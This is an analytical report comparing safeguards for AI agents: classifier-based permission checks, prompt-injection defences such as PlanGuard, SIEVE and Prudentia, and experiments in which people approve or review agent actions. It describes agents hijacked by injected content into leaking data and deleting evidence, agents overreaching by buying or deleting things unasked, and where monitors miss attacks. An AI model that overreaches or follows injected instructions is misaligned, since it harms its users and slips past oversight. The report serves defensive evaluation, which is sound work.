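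| Claude models, permissions bypassed | None | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | Probe and classifier | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |

(The count in the third row assumes that the average covers the same three Claude models.)

Most of the difference between the products came from the models. Without any check, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 200 times as often as against the Claude models. This left only about two successful attacks for auto mode to stop. Auto-review and the sandbox had many more to stop, and they reduced the number of successes from 137 to 42, or by 69%. These results don't show that auto mode is the better check, because nobody tested it with a model against which a fifth of the attacks succeeded.

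The zero also has a margin of error. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For 720 attempts, that is 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not fully independent, since a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If each scenario counts as a single trial, n is 72 and the upper limit is about 4%. The test is good evidence that these attacks rarely work on these models, but it can't show that auto mode lowered the rate from 0.09%.

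Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not tuned to any model in the comparison. Because Opus 4.7 is related to the three Claude models, the attacks might have been more dangerous to them than to GPT-5.6 Sol. They might also have been less dangerous, if Anthropic had trained its newer models to resist whatever had worked on Opus 4.7. In either case, the 0.09% is far below the 31.5% that an adaptive attacker achieved against Opus 4.8 in May. The newer models may be much stronger, but the attackers were also weaker because they could not adjust their attacks.

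To treat the products alike, Trajectory Labs tested them with its own browser connection, without the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's Chrome extensions. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often in browser tasks, so leaving out the safeguards could have affected OpenAI's results most. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort. Anthropic notes that shortly before the results appeared, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which might have done better.

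### False alarms and misses in auto mode

Injection is only one of the dangers that auto mode has to catch, and Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to overreach. The error rates it published in March 2026 show what the classifier's second, slower stage gains and loses:

| Test set | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
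| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases of overreach, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The larger set of generated leaks gives a more precise estimate, but those attempts may be easier to recognise than overreach by an agent that is trying to help.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and what each error costs. Let p be the share of calls that are dangerous, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The second stage adds 0.17 − 0.066 = 0.104 misses per dangerous call and removes 0.085 − 0.004 = 0.081 false alarms per harmless one. It lowers the total cost if

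0.104 × p × M < 0.081 × (1 − p) × F

If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth using as long as a missed dangerous call does less harm than about 780 false alarms. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 false alarms. These shares are only examples, since Anthropic did not publish the real share of dangerous calls.

A false alarm often does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way and the user may notice nothing. If each workaround takes five seconds, 780 false alarms delay the agent by about an hour in total, which is far less harmful than deleting a production database. On that basis, the quick filter alone would be the better choice for an agent with access to such a database.

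But false alarms also eventually interrupt the work, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session. Harmless work alone would reach that limit after about 235 checked calls on average at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. The second stage therefore lets an agent work for hours unattended. Anthropic accepts that the balance is wrong for some uses, and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

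Later tests of auto mode used different sets of dangerous actions. In a study that Anthropic ran mainly to measure human approvers, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. These commands were planted and clearly dangerous, so they should be easier to catch than the real overreach in the earlier test, where the miss rate was 17%. The lower rate therefore does not show that the classifier had improved.

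### Apollo Research's retest

A developer that fixes the failures it has been shown can easily believe its check has improved when the check has only memorised those cases. Anthropic's two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was designed to distinguish memorisation from real improvement. Apollo inserted three sets of synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats.

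Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had got past the classifier, along with recommendations. Anthropic responded mainly by having software give the classifier more facts about the code repository. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

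Over the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are the better evidence because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to them. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, the new version would miss half of those and 2% of the other 88, or about eight in total. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to new attacks.

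More context helped here, but the agent's prose and tool results had made the classifier worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, so the kind of context seems to matter more than the amount.

Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the new version, so it's unclear whether the classifier catches more attacks simply by blocking more of everything. The extra facts could instead reduce false alarms as well as misses, for instance by showing that a code upload is going to a private repository. The 7% figure doesn't apply to everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than what Claude does unprompted.

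### Auto-review by type of danger

OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, published in April 2026, vary with the kind of danger. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses, on several sets of mostly synthetic cases:

| Test set | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
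| Injection: all categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The headline recall for injection was 99.3%, but a footnote reports that it dropped to 90.2% when deletion and tampering were added. That made the miss rate 14 times as high, so the reviewer must have done much worse on the added categories. If they made up half of all the cases, for example, its recall on them would have been about 81%.

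Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because they were not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. This is a reasonable defence if the deleted file was trivial, but the recall figure still depends partly on what somebody counts as serious harm. A user whose agent deletes a file on a stranger's instructions may judge the harm differently, and a synthetic test has no such users to consult.

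MonitoringBench uses a more lenient rule: the reviewer succeeds if it would refuse at least one action in a sequence, even if it misses several harmful ones. A late refusal can still reveal that something has gone wrong, but it can't recover data the agent has already sent out.

OpenAI measured false alarms on real requests from its own staff. The reviewer refused 0.9% of the actions that users had approved. Refusals made up 0.07% of all actions, including those that needed no review. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. Auto-review's 0.9% isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because only requests to leave the sandbox reach OpenAI's reviewer.

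The 99.3% recall is much higher than the 69% of successful attacks that Auto-review and the sandbox removed in Trajectory Labs' test, but the two figures measure different parts of the system. Recall covers only the actions that the reviewer judges, while Trajectory Labs counted every attack that reached its goal by any route. The tests also used different attacks and different versions of the software.

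A model's resistance to injection also doesn't show how often it will go beyond what the user intended. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the model resisted injection better than its predecessors but was more likely than GPT-5.5 to overreach in coding tasks, though still at a low rate. OpenAI improved both injection resistance and overreach with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

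### Plans and data-flow rules compared

The research systems PlanGuard, SIEVE and Prudentia have published results on security, but their tests differ so much that the numbers need to be read with the set-ups beside them:

| | PlanGuard | SIEVE | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and model | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AgentDojo, GPT-5 |
| Attack success | 72.8% without it, 0% with it | 12.0% without it, 0.34% with it | 0%, partly by assumption |
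| Harmless work | 1.49% of harmless cases blocked | 87.6% of tasks completed, against 89.7% without it | 80.0% of tasks completed, against 72.3% for a basic agent |
| Human interventions | None, because it never asks | Not reported; a model played the user | 7.3 in total, against 52.0 for a basic agent |

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. They isolated the check's contribution by telling the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, which switched off much of the model's own resistance. The 72.8% success rate for attacks without the check therefore doesn't show how often DeepSeek-V3.2 normally follows injected commands. Even with this instruction, the model followed 88.7% of commands to steal data but only 56.9% of those to do direct harm, such as moving money or unlocking a door.

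PlanGuard stopped every attack, and so did a version without its intent verifier. Exact matching against the plan was enough to stop them, because it refuses any action that the plan doesn't contain. But without the verifier, the false-alarm rate was 27% on one half of the benchmark and 38% on the other. The verifier lowered these rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

That result is impressive for attacks that need an unexpected tool, which seem to make up most of InjecAgent. The benchmark has 17 tools for the users' tasks and a separate list of 62 for the attackers' goals. Gong and Deng's result of zero does not necessarily extend to a forged invoice, which needs only the tool that the user's task already requires.

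SIEVE's results differed widely between two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, it let through 0.34% of attacks. The attacks no longer distracted its agent, which therefore completed more tasks under attack than an undefended agent did (86.4% compared with 81.7%). With MELON, an earlier defence, only 0.16% of attacks got through, but the agent completed just 43.8% of tasks under attack. On AgentLure, SIEVE let through 5.94% of attacks, about 17 times its rate on AgentDojo, though the two tests also used different DeepSeek models.

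In 17 of SIEVE's 19 failures on AgentLure, the attacker had tampered with a handover, a skill file or a workflow that the user had told the agent to follow. Liang and colleagues found that all 19 happened because the attacker had completely replaced the genuine content, so SIEVE had nothing to compare the replacement with. These are the indistinguishable cases of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem.

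AgentLure also shows that a rigid plan can keep an agent from completing its tasks. IPIGuard, which makes the agent follow a graph of tool calls drawn up in advance, let through only 2.81% of attacks, fewer than SIEVE did. But when nobody was attacking, the agent completed 42.5% of its tasks with IPIGuard, compared with 97.5% with SIEVE. When the right action depends on what a document contains, a plan written before the agent reads the document will often be wrong. PlanGuard also relies on such a plan, so its low false-alarm rate on InjecAgent may not hold for tasks of this kind.

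SIEVE's balance between security and task completion also depends on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, SIEVE cut attack success on AgentLure from 22.5% to 2.5%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 31.9% to 20.6%. In a separate test on AgentDojo with Kimi K2, Liang and colleagues removed the estimate of necessity from SIEVE's score. Attack success rose from 0.53% to 4.95%, and task completion under attack fell from 82.5% to 66.5%.

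SIEVE can also ask the user questions, which makes its completion figures harder to interpret. Completing 97.5% of tasks with one question per hundred tasks is very different from doing so with a question in every task, and Liang and colleagues did not report how often SIEVE asked. In the tests, a language model that had seen only the original instruction answered in the user's place.

SIEVE sent about two actions per task to its second layer, compared with 3.6 when every monitored action went there. This cut the time per task from 2.74 to 2.07 seconds without reducing task completion. SIEVE used about 27% of its tokens on defence.

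Kolluri and colleagues counted the human interventions that Liang and colleagues left out. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed 7.3 approvals or endorsements, on average, across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed. A basic agent that asked before every consequential action needed 52.0, and FIDES, the system Prudentia extends, needed 41.3. Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without human help, compared with 35.1% for the basic agent.

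Prudentia's advantage was smaller with weaker models and partly reversed with GPT-4o, which completed 61.4% of tasks with Prudentia even with unlimited approvals, against 72.2% as a basic agent, and needed three times as many interventions as with FIDES. Planning around security labels apparently requires a sufficiently capable model. In the banking tasks, GPT-4o also cost more with Prudentia, about 3.9 cents per task against 0.4 cents for a basic agent with the same data-flow rules, although Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

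Prudentia's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo depends on the assumption that people refuse malicious actions. Its zero rate on WASP is stronger evidence because it needed no approvals there. On WASP, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6–29.2% of cases on a simulated GitLab site and 36.1–61.1% on a simulated Reddit, depending on the model. However, WASP's tasks never depend on what a stranger has written, so Prudentia's result may not carry over to tasks that do.

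## Experiments with people as approvers

Prudentia's perfect record on AgentDojo depended on the assumption that people refuse malicious actions, and in SIEVE's tests a language model answered in the user's place. In four experiments from 2026, real people answered permission prompts while coding, did office work with a compromised agent, supervised an overeager assistant, or reviewed an agent's requests one after another. In every experiment, they missed much of what they should have caught, from about a quarter of the harmful requests with the best screen to more than nine in ten attacks in the worst case.

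### Earlier research on warnings

Computer users were clicking through warnings long before AI agents existed. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users accepted more readily when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, presumably because they had clicked through so many such agreements. Button text that presented the decision as voluntary made them less likely to accept.

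Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure it over a working week. Attention to warnings partly recovered between days but still declined overall. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less. Warnings that changed their appearance, for example with a new colour or a small animation, held attention better in both experiments.

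*The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to routine notifications carries over to security warnings, even when a person can consciously tell the two apart. An agent's harmless prompts may therefore weaken the user's response to a dangerous one. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment that resembled this situation. After people had answered a rapid series of dialogs, the experimenters changed the message, and only 14% noticed immediately.

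People do heed some warnings, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through only 9–23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate. Certificate warnings often have a harmless cause, such as a badly configured server. Users clicked through the most common certificate error most often and most quickly. Users who seemed more technically skilled clicked through some kinds of warning more often than other users did.

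Akhawe and Felt also found that laboratory studies had made users look more careless than they were. In two studies, 55–80% of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning, but the rate for a similar warning in ordinary use was 33%. In one of the studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. All four 2026 experiments took place in simulations, so they may have the same bias.

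### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the experimenters were interested in their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

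The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many sessions, chance could shift the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. The decline among testers is consistent with habituation, but other differences between them may have contributed. For example, testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may tend to approve quickly, and Anthropic did not report whether it randomized the timing of the command.

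Approval fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had blocked commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still approved the other 874. Years of similar prompts may have habituated some testers before the session began. Others may not have understood the command or seen a reason to care about it.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because a command that deletes files does no harm in a disposable environment and approving everything let them finish sooner. A developer working on a company's live systems would probably read more carefully. But even if developers normally block three times the share of such commands that the testers did, they would catch only about 41%, less than half the share that auto mode catches.

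Anthropic also did not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused or how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Excessive blocking is unlikely to explain auto mode's lead, however, because its false-alarm rate was 0.4% on real commands by Anthropic's staff. Willison, who is generally wary of protections that rely on AI, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

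### What a second approver adds

If people and software missed different commands, using both would be much safer than using either. Anthropic published enough to work this out. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
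| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than auto mode alone (89.0%). To stop those six, the testers would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Perhaps commands that a model misclassifies as harmless also tend to look harmless to people. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate the benefit of adding a second approver.

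The result is far worse if either approval is enough, because only the 137 commands that both blocked (13%) would have been stopped. Products partly adopt this arrangement when they let users overrule the software. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, and Codex lets the user approve one retry of a refused action. People may look harder at a request that software has just refused than at a routine one, but the experiment did not test that.

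### Noticing that an agent is compromised

Users who see a permission prompt at least know that they have a decision to make. The participants in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) received no such signal about the attack, or only a general warning. The researchers built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with realistic documents, a working email program and agents for nine tasks, including choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering emails and comparing travel options. In each task, an attack caused the agent to mislead or harm the person using it. For instance, the recruitment agent favoured the wrong candidate, and the email agent sent private information to an outsider and deleted the evidence.

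The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job. Each did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. After each task, Li and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Answers of "yes" and "unsure" counted as perceiving the attack. To count as identifying it, a participant also had to describe correctly what had happened.

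The paper's best-known figures are that 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it. Both come from the group with the weakest protection, a single notice about possible risks at the start of the session. Across all groups, 14.1% perceived the attack. These percentages seem to be shares of tasks, although they are presented in the paper as shares of participants. In another analysis, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, perceived an attack. The higher figure would make sense if it included everyone who noticed an attack in any of three tasks.

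Li and colleagues compared the notice with two stronger warnings. One placed a small reminder beside every reply from the agent. The other interrupted the work with an alert when the agent's output was suspicious, and the participant had to acknowledge it before continuing. Each participant saw only one of the three:

| Warning | All participants | Technical experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
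| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Both stronger warnings more than doubled the rate of perception. The five-point difference between them is less certain because the groups were small. The paper's text reports about 100 people for each warning, but its tables report 183, 60 and 60, so the precision of its results is hard to judge. Correct identification apparently rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert.

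The alert helped most when participants could easily check the agent's work. The share who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task and from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task. A person can spot a strange word in a letter at a glance, but has to search through messages to find the email attack or recalculate a price to find the travel one. The benefit of an alert also depends on software recognising suspicious output.

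Some participants trusted the agent more because of the warnings. One said an alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". Participants who had missed the attack under the stronger warnings often reported increased trust afterwards.

Technical experts perceived slightly fewer attacks than other participants with each of the three warnings. In one programming task, they perceived none, compared with 8.1% for the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output while trusting the process that produced it. But gaps of three or four points between groups of this size could easily arise by chance, so the evidence that technical expertise gives little protection is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

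Participants who felt prepared did not notice more attacks either. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants said they often checked AI output, and a similar share felt confident of spotting its problems. Those with high confidence noticed 8.0% of attacks, and those with low confidence noticed 8.9%. People who reported low trust in the agent during a task noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for those who trusted it. However, they rated their trust after the task, so noticing something wrong may have caused the distrust, rather than the reverse.

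HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they would have approved an action. The 91.4% who missed it under the static notice should therefore not be compared with the 86.4% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. A confirmation in the email task would have shown the participant that a message was about to go to a stranger, which might have exposed the attack. On the other hand, some of those who answered "unsure" may only have noticed an ordinary AI mistake. The lower identification rate avoids that problem, but it is a stricter test than safety requires, since a user can refuse a strange request without understanding the attack behind it.

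### Rules that people write in advance

If people answer individual prompts badly, they might do better by setting limits before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The assistant proposed these extra actions without any attacker involved, apparently to be helpful.

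Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- With per-action approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant.
- With standing rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Software then applied the rules, and the five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

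The standing rules gave the weakest protection:

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants let the assistant complete most of the required work under all three arrangements.

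The 35 participants settled very little in advance with their rules. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent proposes something, as per-action approval does.

Across these participants, the assistant proposed 245 actions that nobody had requested. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who approved 133 and denied 66. In total, 148 of the unrequested actions went ahead.

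The rules themselves blocked slightly more overreach than they let through. The loss came from the answers to prompts, where participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% under per-action approval. If they had also approved 40%, they would have let through about 95 of the 245 actions and blocked 61%, about as much as the people who decided everything case by case.

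Yan could not establish why people who had written rules approved more. Their ability to ban actions they strongly objected to, and so never see prompts about them, may account for some of the increase, but it cannot explain why more overreach went ahead overall. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risk, or took a prompt as a sign that the rules were working. Having fewer prompts doesn't seem to be the reason, since participants with automated review saw about as many and approved 46%.

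A software check can lose its benefit when it leaves the decision to a person, as happened in the group with automated review. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with three required ones, and participants approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. If the model had blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the 11 required ones, including the ride to the airport.

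Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Users are entitled to extend an agent's task, and someone offered $12 travel insurance may decide to buy it. When the assistant proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of people agreed under per-action approval, as did everyone who was asked because of a standing rule. Most people evidently didn't see the call as a problem. Excluding it, the approval rates for overreach were 32% with per-action approval and 61% with standing rules, so the gap remains.

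Some approvals also contradicted what participants had said earlier. Before the simulation, they gave their preferences about two examples from each category. People with standing rules later received prompts for 56 unrequested actions that matched an example they had said should never happen, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, so a check that compares actions with the user's wishes has to allow for those wishes changing when a prompt appears.

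"Never" would have been the better rule for reading private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a ban would have stopped them without blocking any useful work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it and only ten chose "never". They could not know what the assistant would propose, and a permanent ban may have seemed rash. In each of the other three categories, one rule had to cover both required and unrequested actions, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right every time.

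Yan suggests that software could offer narrower rules based on a user's past approvals, such as one allowing messages to a single familiar recipient. These might settle more decisions in advance, but they would also preserve careless approvals, as the "allow similar" option did in Kodathala and colleagues' simulations.

The groups were not formed entirely at random. After the first round of recruitment, only 16 usable participants had standing rules, so Yan recruited more for that group alone. Among the 94 people from the first round, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval. The simulation lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so it is weak evidence on whether people would improve their rules with experience.

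Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, even though one let through much more overreach than the others. A product team that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed this difference.

### Showing what an action would accomplish

An approval prompt may describe the proposed action accurately and still omit the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request reveals that the attachment breaks the user's instruction.

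Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked them to review an agent's requests. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960. The volunteers used one of four screens, with 20 people for each:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact content of the tool call.
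- The chronological log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

In the invoice example, the consequence screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. It did not flag this as a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction, which appeared at the top in the user's own words.

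| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the conventional prompt and the consequence screen. Most of the reduction came from giving people more facts. Volunteers who saw the detailed prompt still approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, which suggests that an accurate description of the call alone is not enough. Kodathala and colleagues' simulated approvers stopped attacks by comparing an accurate card with the task. Many volunteers could not make that comparison because the violation depended on earlier steps that the detailed prompt left out.

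The separate benefit of organising the facts is less certain. The consequence screen and the log held the same information, and volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the screen and 39 of 120 with the log. Hossain and colleagues estimated that, after adjustment, the screen lowered approval of unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They estimated that it also lowered approval of legitimate requests by 1.7 points, and that interval also included zero. The screen seemed to save about five seconds per decision.

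The consequence screen had no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either display. A single sentence may be too short to explain how private data passed through several files before reaching the one the agent would send.

Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which must be far more than most users would see. Suppose again that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and that a user approves and refuses them at the same rates as the volunteers. With the conventional prompt, the user would approve 11 dangerous actions and refuse about 82 harmless ones. With the consequence screen, the user would approve about five dangerous actions and refuse about 139 harmless ones, and would spend nearly five hours longer on the decisions than with the conventional prompt. The extra time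 and refusals might be worthwhile for bank transfers, but not for calendar entries.

The volunteers' rates would probably change if violations were rare. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habituation would then become the main danger.

The experiment also assumed that the statements on the consequence screen were correct. In practice, a software monitor has to trace where each file came from and work out the effect. In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless cases. If it misses a violation, a screen that shows no problem may reassure the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues therefore let reviewers open the events behind each statement and propose testing whether people would catch an incorrect statement.

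When the monitor blocked actions on its own, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The volunteers reviewed different scenarios, so these figures don't prove that the monitor judged actions better than they did. But the results do suggest reserving human review for cases where the monitor lacks the evidence to decide, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

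### Why the refusal rates differ

Three of the experiments measured whether people refused a harmful or unrequested action:

| Experiment | Bad requests each person saw | Participant's main job | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One, sometimes after more than 50 harmless prompts | Coding | 14% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | Supervising an assistant | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | Reviewing requests | 45% |
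| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 6 of 12 | Reviewing requests | 76% |

Anthropic's testers had more technical experience than Yan's participants but refused far less often. The difference in their tasks is a more likely explanation than their ability. The testers were trying to write software, and the prompts interrupted them. Yan's participants only had to decide what the assistant could do, and they read descriptions in everyday language. About one in three of the actions they reviewed was unrequested. Ordinary use is closer to Anthropic's experiment in that few prompts involve anything wrong, but people have more to lose when the files or money are their own.

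Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw an even larger share of bad requests than Yan's participants, yet refused fewer of them with the conventional prompt. In Yan's study, anyone who remembered the task could tell from the description that the agent had overreached, as with the unrequested lounge pass. In Hossain's, the invoice report looked legitimate until the reviewer saw how the agent had made it. Reading the prompt carefully could not supply that missing information, which is why extra facts helped these volunteers. More facts might do little for a tester who no longer reads the prompt.

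The experiments seem to conflict on whether people are more careful when they are asked for approval less often. Anthropic's testers blocked less after dozens of prompts, which suggests that fewer prompts would help. But Yan's participants refused no more overreach when automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue, so Yan's result doesn't rule out a benefit over a working day. It shows that people may approve nearly half of the overreach put to them even when software has removed many of the routine questions.

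Neither Anthropic's results nor Yan's support treating a person's approval as a dependable backup for software. In Anthropic's experiment, a human check on every command would have added six catches to auto mode's 937. In Yan's, the software referred every unrequested action to a person, and people approved 46% of them. HAT-Lab and the consequence screen suggest that it is better to interrupt people only when something looks wrong and to show them evidence they can check quickly. That can be hard in practice, since 85% of attacks in HAT-Lab's email task went unnoticed even with an alert.

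## Approval and friction in deployed products

Participants in an experiment usually know that somebody is watching, and the files at risk are rarely their own. Usage records avoid both problems, but they seldom show which requests a user should have refused. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

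Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many users approve by reflex. But it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those. Suppose a share b of prompts are dangerous, and that a user has a miss rate of m and a false-alarm rate of f. The approval rate is then

A = (1 − b)(1 − f) + bm

If b is 1% and f is 2%, a user who catches every dangerous request approves 97.0% of prompts and a user who catches none approves 98.0%, so the approval rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

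Automated reviewers also approve most requests. Codex's Auto-review approves around 99% of the requests it receives, which Trębacz and colleagues present as evidence that it is easy to work with. The two products' rates aren't directly comparable because they send different requests for review, but a 99% approval rate doesn't by itself show that the software has stopped checking requests carefully.

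When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests for a single permission. Users evidently don't approve everything they are shown. But the difference doesn't measure how carelessly they treat commands. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, but they rarely have such a reason to reject a command that runs the project's tests.

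Between March and August, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing. Auto mode also became available in March, so some of the people most bothered by prompts may have stopped answering them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports its interpretation better, because the testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

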